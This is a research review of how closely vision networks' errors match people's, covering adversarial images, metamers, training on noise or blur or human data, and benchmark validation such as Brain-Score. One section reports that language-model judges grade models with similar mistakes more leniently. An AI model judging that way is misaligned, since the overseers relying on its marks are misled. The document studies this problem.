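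The choice of labels also had a large effect. Dujmović and colleagues tested 200 people on ten of the pictures, with four labels for each. Half the participants saw random alternatives to the network's label, and half saw alternatives that shared a visible feature with the picture. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the similar alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

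The last column below adjusts agreement for guessing, using the same formula as kappa.

| Labels offered | Agreement | Chance | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Four labels, random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Four labels, similar alternatives | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |

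The last two rows use the same ten pictures, so the drop from 33% to 5% comes from the different answer options. People could tell that an orange curve was more like a volcano than like a random object, but they had little basis for preferring a volcano to a table lamp. The network had 1,000 labels to choose from and was more than 99% confident in its answer.

The low figure, too, depends partly on the alternative labels, which Dujmović and colleagues chose to be tempting. With another set of pictures, which at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way, similar alternatives pushed people's agreement with the networks below chance. A forced-choice score on such images therefore reflects both the picture and the labels offered.

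The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably didn't recognise most of the objects spontaneously. They compare the task to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A standard classifier has to pick a label, so its output can't reflect this difference. Zhou and Firestone's experiments show that people can often notice some features associated with the network's label, but Dujmović and colleagues show that those features are rarely enough for a person to identify the object.

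In other images, people may be unable to see the features that a network responds to. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon, because the changes are too fine for human eyes. In Firestone's terms, this would be a limit on performance rather than competence. But fine detail can't explain every failure, since people also classify patterns differently from networks when they can see the colours and shapes clearly.

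### Metamers

While an adversarial image shows that a network responds to something people largely ignore, a *metamer* can show that it ignores something people need. The term comes from research on human perception, where it means stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as two different mixtures of light that appear as one colour. *MAME*, a paper on finding metamers with human feedback, extends the definition to any system that processes different inputs as equivalent.

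Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks as follows:

1. Show the network a photograph and record its responses at one stage of processing.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same responses at that stage.
4. Check that the match is much closer than for two unrelated photographs, and that the network gives both images the same label.
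5. Ask people to classify the new image.

In a network that passes signals in one direction, two images that produce the same activations at one stage also do so at every later stage, though their activations at earlier stages can differ. Researchers can generate matching images for successive stages to find where the network starts to discard information that people use.

Feather and colleagues tested only whether people put the metamer in the right one of 16 categories. They didn't require it to look identical to the original image, because a person might notice a change in the background that has nothing to do with the object.

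Two groups of 22 and 21 people viewed metamers from ten standard image networks, and recognised fewer of those generated from later stages. At the last stages, their accuracy was close to chance and many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as easily as the original photographs. Three of these networks had ranked among the top four on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. Results were similar for networks that recognise spoken words and for image networks trained without labels. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't make their metamers easier for people to recognise.

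In *adversarial training*, a computer generates adversarial images while the network is learning, and the network learns to give them their original labels. People recognised metamers from networks trained this way more often, although still less well than ordinary photographs. Training on images with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

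Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Much of the mismatch therefore seems specific to each network, rather than a single difference between people and machines.

### Controversial stimuli

Tests with adversarial images usually assume that changing an image hasn't changed the right answer, but a large enough change could turn a cat into something that looks like a dog to people. Golan and colleagues avoid this assumption by looking for an image that one model classifies as a 7, for example, and another as a 3. At least one of the models must then disagree with people, whatever people answer.

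Their score for a candidate image is the smallest of four numbers:

- the probability of a 7 according to model A;
- 1 minus the probability of a 3 according to model A;
- the probability of a 3 according to model B;
- 1 minus the probability of a 7 according to model B.

Suppose model A gives 95% to "7" and 10% to "3", while model B gives 90% to "3" and 20% to "7". Each model contributes two numbers, the probability it gives its own digit and one minus the probability it gives the other digit. These are 0.95 and 0.90 for A, and 0.90 and 0.80 for B. The score is the smallest of the four, 0.80, so high confidence in one model can't make up for uncertainty in the other. The computer starts from noise and changes the image to raise this score. An image counts as sufficiently controversial if it scores at least 0.75.

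The first experiment compared nine models with 30 people, who judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The second compared seven models with 60 people, who judged small pictures of ten kinds of object. People rated how likely each category was to be present and could rate them all at zero, so they didn't have to find a digit in a meaningless pattern.

People often saw nothing recognisable in images generated to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, although each classifier confidently detected a different digit. The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images in each category look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. No model reached the human ceiling.

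The models ranked differently on ordinary images. The model that did best overall on digits predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits less well than the standard classifiers did. In the object experiment, a standard classifier pretrained on ImageNet best predicted people's ratings of ordinary pictures. Including controversial images can therefore change which model appears most human-like.

### Robust networks and human categories

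Adversarial training had made networks' metamers more recognisable, and in the 2019 work people's judgements tended to match those of adversarially trained networks rather than ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues tested whether such training also gives networks human-like categories. They used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers: the CNNs ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L.

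To avoid meaningless patterns, they didn't change pixels directly. They adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs:

1. Choose two classifiers and give each a different target category, such as "lion" and "container ship".
2. Generate 22 candidate images and measure how strongly each classifier favours its own target.
3. Use the best candidates to guide the next batch, for up to 500 rounds.
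4. Repeat from eight starting points and keep the three images with the strongest disagreement.

The experiment used 1,008 images, generated with six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of categories. Sixty people each judged 168 images online with no time limit, and ten people saw each image. They chose between the two target categories and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

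| Comparison | Agreement with individual people's answers |
|---|---|
| Four classifiers, on images made to target them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same, where all ten people agreed | 45.3–54.5% |
| The same, where people were certain | 48.0–52.6% |
| Four classifiers, on images that targeted the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| One person with another, all images | 81.3% |
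| Majority of the other nine people, all images | 85.9% |

On every image, the two targeted classifiers preferred opposite labels and people had to choose one of those labels, so each answer matched one classifier and contradicted the other. The overall average for targeted classifiers therefore had to be 50%, however human-like they were, even on the images that people classified unanimously. For this reason, the figures near 50% do not necessarily indicate random guessing.

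The experiment could still have detected a classifier that was much closer to people than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. No classifier stood out in the real data. When the researchers also took confidence into account, the two CNNs matched people weakly, but far less than people matched each other.

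The unanimous images are stronger evidence of a mismatch than the 50% average. For each one, ten people chose the same label and at least one highly robust classifier ranked the other higher. The 17 additional classifiers give a fairer estimate of the gap because they were not used to make the images. Their labels matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, 14 percentage points below the agreement between people. The more robust classifiers in this group did not reliably match people better.

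The two-label format leaves some doubt about what people saw. Everyone might choose "container ship" over "lion" for a grey, angular shape, even if nobody would have called it a ship unprompted. People's certainty doesn't remove this doubt, because they can be sure which of two labels fits better without thinking that either is right.

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when a photograph changes very slightly. It does little to shape the network's answers on images far from any training photograph, where Reznik and colleagues looked for disagreements. They tested one common form of robustness, to changes of up to 4 steps out of 255 per pixel, and did not test chat models.

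### Extreme images and ordinary errors

A computer that searches thousands of candidates for a disagreement will find unusual cases, but the number it finds doesn't show how often they occur naturally. The four robust classifiers were right on 71% to 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their failures on generated lions and ships don't show which photographs they got wrong, or whether people would get those wrong too.

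The comparison is also unequal, because the experimenter searches for a network's weak points but not for those of a particular person. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each human visual system may have its own weaknesses, which are hard to find because nobody can run the same search on a living brain. Including the 17 classifiers that the search did not target reduces this problem, but the images still came from a search for the failures of similar networks.

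Whether these limits matter depends on the purpose. Security engineers have to consider rare images because an attacker can search for the worst case. Someone who wants to know which holiday photographs a model will mislabel needs evidence from ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues also consider natural images a necessary test, and suggest searching existing collections for photographs on which models disagree. These would separate models better than a random sample, and people would still be judging real photographs.

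## Training models toward human errors, and whether it helps

Researchers have tried to make networks see more like people by training them on noisy or blurred images, maps of the image regions people find informative, monkey brain activity and human judgements of similarity. Most of these methods improved accuracy on at least some unfamiliar images. There is less evidence that they made the networks' errors more human-like, because few of the studies compared errors image by image. It is also unclear whether human-like errors are desirable, especially when a person checks the model's answers.

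Training experiments can show what causes a model's errors, which comparisons of finished models can't. CLIP makes more human-like errors than AlexNet, but the two differ in size, design, data and training method, and any of these could be the reason. In a training experiment, researchers train copies of one network identically except for a single change. If the copies make different errors, the change is responsible, although it may have altered several things inside the network.

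### Noise

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, first found a difference in how well 20 people and eight standard CNNs could name objects hidden in two kinds of noise. One kind varied independently from pixel to pixel, like television static. The other, made by phase scrambling, formed cloudy blotches. The table shows the proportion of signal in the picture that an observer needed to reach 50% accuracy, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (a clean picture).

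| Observer | Static | Blotches |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Eight standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People coped with far more blotchy noise and static than the networks did. Blotches were harder than static for people, but static was harder for seven of the eight networks. An observer can reduce the effect of static by averaging over neighbouring pixels, which the networks evidently weren't doing well.

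The team then retrained one of the networks, VGG-19. Training it only on noisy pictures made it worse at recognising clean ones, but training it on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with both kinds of noise avoided this problem. The retrained network needed less signal than any of the 20 people, and like them it did worse with blotches than with static.

To compare individual pictures, the team showed people 800 photographs that slowly emerged from static. People pressed a key when they thought they could name the object, and earned more for being right early. The team averaged the results into a human threshold for each photograph. These thresholds had a correlation of 0.24 with those of a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures, and 0.53 with those of the noise-trained copy. The noise-trained copy therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation between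 photographs, compared with 6% for the one trained on clean pictures.

Noise training therefore made the network more like people, but a large gap remained, since the thresholds of two halves of the human group correlated with each other at 0.94. The comparison also used a kind of noise the network had trained on, and it looked at how hard each picture was for people and the network, not which wrong answers they gave.

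The benefits carried over to some new inputs. Networks trained on static got better at recognising objects in salt-and-pepper noise. Training on blotches alone helped with pictures that contained only fine detail but made the network somewhat worse on pictures that contained only coarse detail. Jang and colleagues also collected 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather and 102 in clear conditions. A noise-trained network and a standard one did equally well on the clear photographs, but the noise-trained one did better on the bad-weather photographs, especially when visibility was poor.

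### Blur

Most photographs in training collections are sharp, but much of what people see is not, because it is out of focus or away from the centre of gaze. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, tested whether this difference in experience matters. They trained eight CNN designs in three ways:

- on sharp pictures only;
- with weak blur, where 69% of pictures stayed sharp and the rest followed measurements of how blurred things look to people doing everyday tasks such as making a sandwich;
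- with strong blur, where sharp pictures and four increasing levels of blur were equally common.

Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 distortions in a version of ImageNet-C. Training on strong blur helped with other kinds of blur, random noise and compression, but not with low contrast, fog, frost or snow.

Jang and Tong also tested the networks on the 17 picture sets in model-vs-human. Both accuracy and error consistency (EC) with people rose, and training with strong blur produced the largest gains. Only one of the 17 sets contained blurred pictures, so the training did not simply match the test. This is the most direct evidence that a change in training can make a network's errors more like people's.

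Higher accuracy can raise EC by itself, but probably not by much here. Suppose people are right on 75% of pictures, and a network copies their outcomes, right or wrong, on 20% of pictures, with its other outcomes independent of theirs. If the network's accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while it copies the same share, its EC rises only from 0.15 to 0.17. A much larger rise would mean that the pattern of errors had changed too.

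The reason blur training works is less certain. The strong-blur networks chose the shape in shape-and-texture pictures more than 60% of the time, much more often than standard networks but less often than people. In a similar experiment, *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, networks trained on both sharp and blurred pictures became about as tolerant of blur as people but improved little, if at all, at recognising overall shape. The amount of blur may explain the difference, because Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks also shifted only slightly towards shape.

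Some of the benefit may come from removing fine detail rather than from learning anything new about shape. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that blurring an ordinary classifier's input partly reproduces the human-like behaviour that researchers had credited to image-generating models (cited in Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*).

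### Naming pictures and modelling them

An ordinary classifier learns only to tell categories apart, while a *generative* model learns what pictures look like. Some researchers think human vision works more like a generative model. Earlier comparisons were inconclusive because the two kinds of model usually also differed in size, design and data. Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network that can learn both tasks at once. They trained 11 versions, varying a setting, α, from 0 (only classifying pictures) to 1 (only modelling them).

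They compared these versions with people on six benchmarks: error consistency on distorted pictures, shape bias, judgements of surface gloss, similarity between image patches, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and which parts of a picture matter. The most human-like version was never at either end of the scale and was often near the middle.

The first of these findings is weak evidence that a mixture helps. If the best of the 11 settings were random on each benchmark, there would still be about a 30% chance that none of the six best settings was at either end. The clustering near the middle is stronger evidence. The best setting also differed between benchmarks, so the result doesn't identify one training recipe that makes a network human-like in every respect.

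### Maps of what people find informative

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) trained networks using information about how people recognise objects, rather than changing the images with noise or blur. This information came from ClickMe, a game in which a person uncovers parts of a photograph until a partner can name it. The clicks show which parts people consider informative, and they cover 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

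Fel and colleagues made an equivalent map for each network by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. Of 84 networks, the best matched the human maps only 38% as closely as people's maps matched one another. More accurate networks often matched the human maps less closely. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its match was only 22%.

The team then trained four networks with a penalty for differing from the human maps, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong labels. A vision transformer's match with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs improved by 4%. The retrained networks also came closer to maps from a similar game between two people. This matters because the player's partner in ClickMe was a neural network, so players might have learned to click on whatever helped a machine.

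A model can use the same parts of a picture as people do and still give different answers. In a further test, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its most informative pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the original's, although it hadn't been trained to do this. This result is encouraging, but the test compares average accuracy curves rather than answers to individual pictures.

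### Human judgements of similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained networks using people's judgements of which things are alike. Networks usually represent two breeds of dog as similar, but are worse at capturing broader relationships, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One network encoded lizards as similar to plants and fruit, probably because the images shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

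The method has three steps:

1. Adjust a large network, the teacher, to predict which of three pictures people choose as the odd one out.
2. Use the teacher to label a very large number of new sets of three ImageNet photographs.
3. Train other networks, the students, to reproduce those labels.

The teacher model matched 61.7% of human choices in the original data, close to the estimated limit of 66.7%. On new human judgements, when the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the student models' agreement with people's most common choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Images of lizards also moved closer to those of other animals in the student models' representations.

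Retraining also improved accuracy on new inputs. When networks learned each category from a single example, the retrained versions beat the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people classify more accurately. The retrained networks must therefore have stopped making some errors that people don't make. Muttenthaler and colleagues report accuracy but not error consistency (EC) on these photographs, so it isn't clear whether the remaining errors are the ones people make.

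### Monkey brains and adversarial training

Researchers have studied the link between robustness and biological vision from two opposite directions. One is to make networks resistant to adversarial images and check whether they become more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine adversarially trained networks and found that they were much less like ordinary networks, but no closer than other networks to activity in two areas of the macaque visual cortex. Reznik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about people's categories, and recommend measuring robustness and similarity to humans separately.

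In the second, researchers train networks to resemble the brain and check whether they become more robust. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained networks to match activity in the macaque IT cortex. The networks became more resistant to adversarial images, and their behaviour moved closer to people's. These two results are compatible, because brain-like processing could be one of several ways to make a network robust. Other researchers have matched networks to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and according to *Monkey upload*, they mainly report better accuracy and robustness.

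The link between brain activity, robustness and behaviour is still unsettled. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compared many existing networks and found that accuracy on unfamiliar images was a poor guide to how well a network predicts activity in the monkey visual cortex. Only resistance to adversarial images was a good guide, at least for naturalistic pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the nine adversarially trained networks. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions. As scale increased, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, even after their match with brain recordings levelled off.

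### Mistakes people can anticipate

One argument for human-like errors is that they do less harm. In DT Next's *Vision gap*, researchers in visual perception give the example of a hairless Sphynx cat. A system that relies on surface texture might call it an elephant, whereas one that relies more on shape might call it a tiger, which is at least in the cat family. The researchers also worry that a car might mistake a vandalised stop sign for an advertisement, which few drivers would do.

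A second argument for human-like errors is that people can anticipate them. A driver who can barely see through fog will expect the car's camera to have trouble too and slow down. If the camera fails on a clear day because of stickers, the driver has no warning.

This argument works best when people know that a picture is hard. Darkness, distance and heavy blur are obvious, but some pictures mislead people without seeming difficult. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that mild distortion often gave people a "false lead" towards the same wrong label. If a model made the same mistake, a researcher who had tested many people on that picture could predict it. But the model's user would probably make the mistake too, and would take the model's answer as confirmation.

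Training can at least make a network less certain where people hesitate. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured people's doubt by how long they took to choose the odd one out. For broadly different categories, the original networks' uncertainty was almost unrelated to people's response times (correlations of −0.01 to 0.18). After training on human judgements, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.51. A network that is unsure about the same cases as people could usefully flag those cases for help. To test predictability directly, researchers could ask users to predict which pictures a model will get wrong, both before and after such training.

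### Why a checker should make different mistakes

The case against human-like errors is strongest when a person reviews the model's answers. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of pictures. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pictures. More generally, when two observers have the same accuracy *a*:

share both get wrong = (1 − a)² + EC × a(1 − a)

At an EC of 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as high. For 1,000 pictures:

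| EC | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Model's errors that the person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 320 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 240 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 160 | 40% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

Neither the person nor the model has become less accurate, but the person can now correct only 40% of the model's errors instead of 80%. Independent errors also have a drawback, because the person and the model disagree on more pictures and somebody has to decide which is right each time.

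EC overstates the danger when the two observers give different wrong answers. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and the model calls it a sofa, their disagreement still shows that at least one of them is wrong. Of the 120 shared errors at an EC of 0.5, only those with matching labels would go unnoticed. Misclassification agreement (MA) is therefore at least as important as EC for someone designing a system of checks.

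Accuracy can also matter more than independence. A model that is right on 96% of pictures can share errors with people on at most 4% of them. Replacing a model that is 80% accurate and errs independently of people with this one would not increase the number of shared errors and would probably reduce it, so it would make little sense to reject the more accurate model because its few errors are human-like.

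The two arguments are partly about different properties. The harm an error does depends on which wrong label the model gives, while the usefulness of a person checking the model depends on whether the two get the same pictures wrong. A model that occasionally calls a clearly visible cat a tiger makes mild mistakes that a person can easily correct. A model that gives the same wrong labels as its user to the same murky photographs is hard for that user to correct, even if its mistakes are understandable.

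### When language models check each other

As an example of this problem, Goel and colleagues found that language models are lenient towards other models that make similar mistakes. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. But when the researchers used an answer key to mark multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

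Barring models from marking their own work wouldn't solve this. Across the nine judges, the marks correlated with a model's similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation was legitimate, because more accurate models deserved higher marks and also tended to resemble the judges, but accuracy didn't explain all of it.

Differences between models' mistakes were also useful in training. Goel and colleagues used four small models to teach three larger ones on 15 language tasks. The teachers had already trained on each task and averaged 79.2%, while the students averaged 75.1% before training. After learning from the teachers' imperfect answers, the students outperformed them, averaging 82.5%.

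Students tended to improve less when their mistakes were more similar to the teacher's. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the initial difference in accuracy. Students trained by the teacher also correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the teacher got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on the correct answers. This suggests that the students had learned something the larger model lacked.

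Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that similarity causes biased marking or smaller gains. To test this, researchers would have to make a model's mistakes less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. It is plausible that people would be similarly lenient towards a model that shares their misunderstandings, but the study had no human judges.

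### When the test becomes the target

Training a network directly to score high on human-like errors makes the score weaker evidence that the network sees as people do. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. Error consistency (EC) is informative about an ordinary classifier because the classifier wasn't trained on people's mistakes. A network that was trained on them may reproduce them even if it sees quite differently from people.

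A model's EC with people could easily rise without the model becoming any more like a person in how it recognises objects. As an extreme example, suppose a model correctly names all of 1,000 dim photographs, while a typical person gets 750 right. Its EC with that person is 0. A developer then adds a rule that makes the model give a wrong answer on the 250 darkest photographs. If the person fails on 125 of these and 125 of the others, the two now have the same outcome on 750 photographs, and the EC is (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375 = 0.33. This is close to the level of agreement between people, which Chang Ortega and colleagues give as about 0.39.

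MA would detect this trick, since the model's wrong labels would match the person's no more often than chance. But a network could also learn the wrong labels people usually give if its training data included enough of them.

Comparisons of informative regions have a similar weakness. People tend to click near the middle of a photograph, where the object usually is. Fel and colleagues averaged the human maps into one fixed map and compared it with the maps for individual photographs. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than this fixed map did. A network trained to match human maps could therefore improve its score just by favouring the centre.

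Training on a target can also make a test less useful for comparing models. Before Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained their networks, scores on broad similarity judgements spanned about 21 percentage points. Afterwards, they spanned about three, and all were above the 61.9% agreement between people. The networks might still differ in other ways.

Choosing a model by its score has a milder version of this effect, even if the model wasn't trained on the score. If a team trains 11 networks and reports the one with the highest EC, part of that network's lead may be luck, and its EC will probably be lower on new pictures.

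Training on human data can still be useful, but this affects which results count as evidence. A noise-trained network that recognises new objects in the same noise has mostly learned what it was trained to do. Two other results are more convincing because the networks improved at something they were not trained to do: blur-trained networks had higher EC on unblurred pictures, and networks trained on similarity judgements were more accurate on ImageNet-A.

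## How to design such a benchmark and validate it against people

Before relying on a score for human-like errors, researchers have to check it, which psychologists call *validation*. Existing scores do poorly on at least one check, which is whether they agree with each other. When researchers compared 69 measures of how closely vision models resemble people or other primates, the measures barely agreed on which models came closest.

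Validation has five parts, each with its own test.

| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do two halves of the human data agree? | Split the people at random and compare the halves |
| Ceiling | Does a new group of people score as human? | Score new people as if they were models |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score add anything to accuracy? | Shuffle each model's errors without changing its accuracy |
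| Convergent validity | Do different measures agree? | Correlate their scores for the same models |
| Predictive validity | Does a score under one perceptual limit predict errors under another? | Write down the predictions, then test the new limit |

### Reliability

To test reliability, researchers divide the people into two random halves, work out how often each half got each picture right, and correlate the two sets of results. Each half contains only half of the data, so this correlation, *r*, understates the reliability of the whole. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

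reliability of all the data = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the full data is 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75. A perfect model could then correlate with the data at up to the square root of 0.75, or 0.87. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often leave out the square root. A model with a correlation of 0.75 would then look perfect, although it explains only three-quarters of the variation that a perfect model could.

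Maier and colleagues studied brain recordings, where the same problem arises, and found that each common way of estimating the ceiling underestimates it in some settings. This makes every model look closer to human than it is. One method, for example, treats any difference between repeated presentations as noise, so if the presentations were to different people, it counts real differences between those people as noise too.

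Averaging over enough people can give highly reliable results even if each person's answers are erratic. In the shape-matching experiment, for example, the average answers from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93. A benchmark that compares individuals should therefore also show each person some pictures twice, to check whether their answers are consistent.

### Testing the ceiling with new people

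A benchmark's ceiling usually comes from the same people who supplied the reference answers. A stricter check is to recruit new people, score each of them as if they were a model, and see whether they reach the ceiling.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a formal rule for deciding when a model has reached the human level, which works for behaviour as well as brain activity:

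1. Measure the difference between every pair of people.
2. Measure the difference between the model and each person.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of differences could come from the same distribution.
4. Pass the model if the test finds no significant difference and the model's differences from people are not systematically larger.

The third step is too easy to pass with few people. Three people give three human pairs and three model-human pairs. Even if the model differs from each person more than any two people differ from each other, a standard rank test can't reach significance at the usual 5% level, because there are only 20 possible orderings. The fourth step helps, but researchers have to choose their own statistic for it. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a difference matters, and to confirm that new people pass the test while a model that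 is clearly not human-like fails.

Feather and colleagues also distinguish two ceilings that researchers often confuse. The first is how well a person's or animal's responses agree with their own on repeated trials, and the second is how well they agree with another individual's. The second is usually lower. On a standard set of recordings from the macaque IT cortex, models reach about 90% of the level at which one animal's activity predicts another's. The same models seem to fall much further short of the first ceiling. Feather and colleagues recommend reporting both, and conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small gains on this one.

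### Separating human-likeness from accuracy

On five of the 17 picture sets in model-vs-human, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency (EC) with people. Ranking models by EC on those sets gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so EC has little discriminant validity there.

A simple test is to shuffle a model's answers among pictures of the same category and difficulty. The shuffled copy has the same accuracy and the same mix of wrong answers, but its errors no longer depend on the particular picture. If the real model has an error consistency of 0.25 with people and its shuffled copy has 0.15, only the remaining 0.10 reflects agreement about individual pictures.

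*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), a study that trained language models to resemble recordings of brain activity, shows how much such a control can matter. A model without this training had an alignment score of 0.095. Training it towards control targets without the brain content raised the score to 0.31, and using the real recordings added only another 0.028. Across the comparisons, the controls produced 83% to 92% of the score reached with real brain data. Without the controls, a researcher would probably have credited the whole improvement to the brain recordings.

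### Brain-Score

Brain-Score is the best-known attempt to combine many comparisons between models and primates. According to MIT Quest's *brain score* page, it began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project, and researchers can now upload vision and language models to test on dozens of datasets.

The first version of *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) averaged three scores. Two of them measured how well a network's internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in V4 and the IT cortex, two areas of the macaque visual system. The data came from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, recorded while two monkeys looked at 2,560 pictures. For each site, a program used some of the pictures to fit a combination of the network's responses that predicted the site's activity, then tested that combination on the remaining pictures.

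The third score compared the network's behaviour with people's. Online, 1,472 people saw pictures for 100 ms and chose between the right object and one of 23 others. The benchmark used the 240 pictures with the most answers. For each picture, it measured how hard people found it to tell the right object from each alternative, then subtracted the average difficulty of that pair of objects. If people find dogs hard to distinguish from bears, for example, a network gets credit only for predicting which pictures of dogs they confuse with bears. A network that is always right can't get a perfect score, because people make mistakes.

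Brain-Score then adjusts for noise in the human data. The behavioural score is:

score = r(model, people) ÷ √(r(people, people) × r(model, model))

Here r(people, people) is the correlation between two halves of the human data, and r(model, model) is 1 for a network that always gives the same answer to the same picture. If such a network correlates with people at 0.30 and the two halves of the human data correlate at 0.36, its score is 0.30 ÷ √0.36 = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50.

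Brain-Score now also includes error consistency (EC). *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* explains that Brain-Score divides a model's EC in each condition by the EC between people in that condition. A model with an EC of 0.20 scores 0.50 if the EC between people is 0.40. However, the EC between people is uncertain too. If its true value could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50, the model's score could range from 0.40 to 0.67, even if the model's own EC were known exactly.

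Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, argue for combining many tests because a model that explains one experiment may fail on the next. They compare vision research to people who each touch one part of an elephant, and they want models that explain all the experiments at once. To be included in the benchmark, a model must take actual images as input, have parts matched to specific brain areas, and be able to attempt the same tasks as people.

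### Criticisms of Brain-Score, and some replies

One criticism is that a model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. Klein and colleagues repeat the example of a digital watch, which predicts the reading of an analogue watch very well but has a different mechanism. Schrimpf and colleagues would accept that a good prediction is not proof. They treat each model as a hypothesis that new data can refute, and argue that something as complex as the brain may not have a simple explanation. This defence works best if the benchmark keeps adding experiments that models could fail, including controlled ones like those from MindSet.

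Another objection is that the scores separate models poorly. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites a finding that networks of very different designs can reach similar scores, and that the variety of their training images was the most consistent influence on the scores. The paper therefore compares the pattern of matches between a network's layers and brain regions with the pattern between two brains. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) lists related objections, including that a score can reflect biases of the regression used to make the predictions, and that simple features can contribute more to the score than complex ones.

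Critics also found that networks' predictions of IT activity depended heavily on the pictures' backgrounds. Feather and colleagues, one of whom helped write the 2020 Brain-Score paper, reply that the IT cortex itself carries information about more than an object's category, so a faithful model's activity should reflect the background if a monkey's does. This is a good reply when the score is used to judge how closely a network matches IT, but it is weaker when someone cites the score as evidence that the network recognises *objects* as primates do, because the match may come mainly from the background.

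### Do different measures agree?

If several measures all capture human-likeness, they should favour the same models. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 80 models with Brain-Score results for all 69 measures considered. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, and some correlations between neural and behavioural scores were negative.

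The behavioural measures in Brain-Score agreed strongly with one another, especially those based on the same pictures and people. This is weak evidence of convergence, since any oddity in the shared data would affect every measure based on them. Ahlert and colleagues added two measures from outside Brain-Score for the 42 models that had every score. Similarity to human maps of informative regions did not correlate significantly with any other measure. Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices correlated more with scores for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other behavioural measures.

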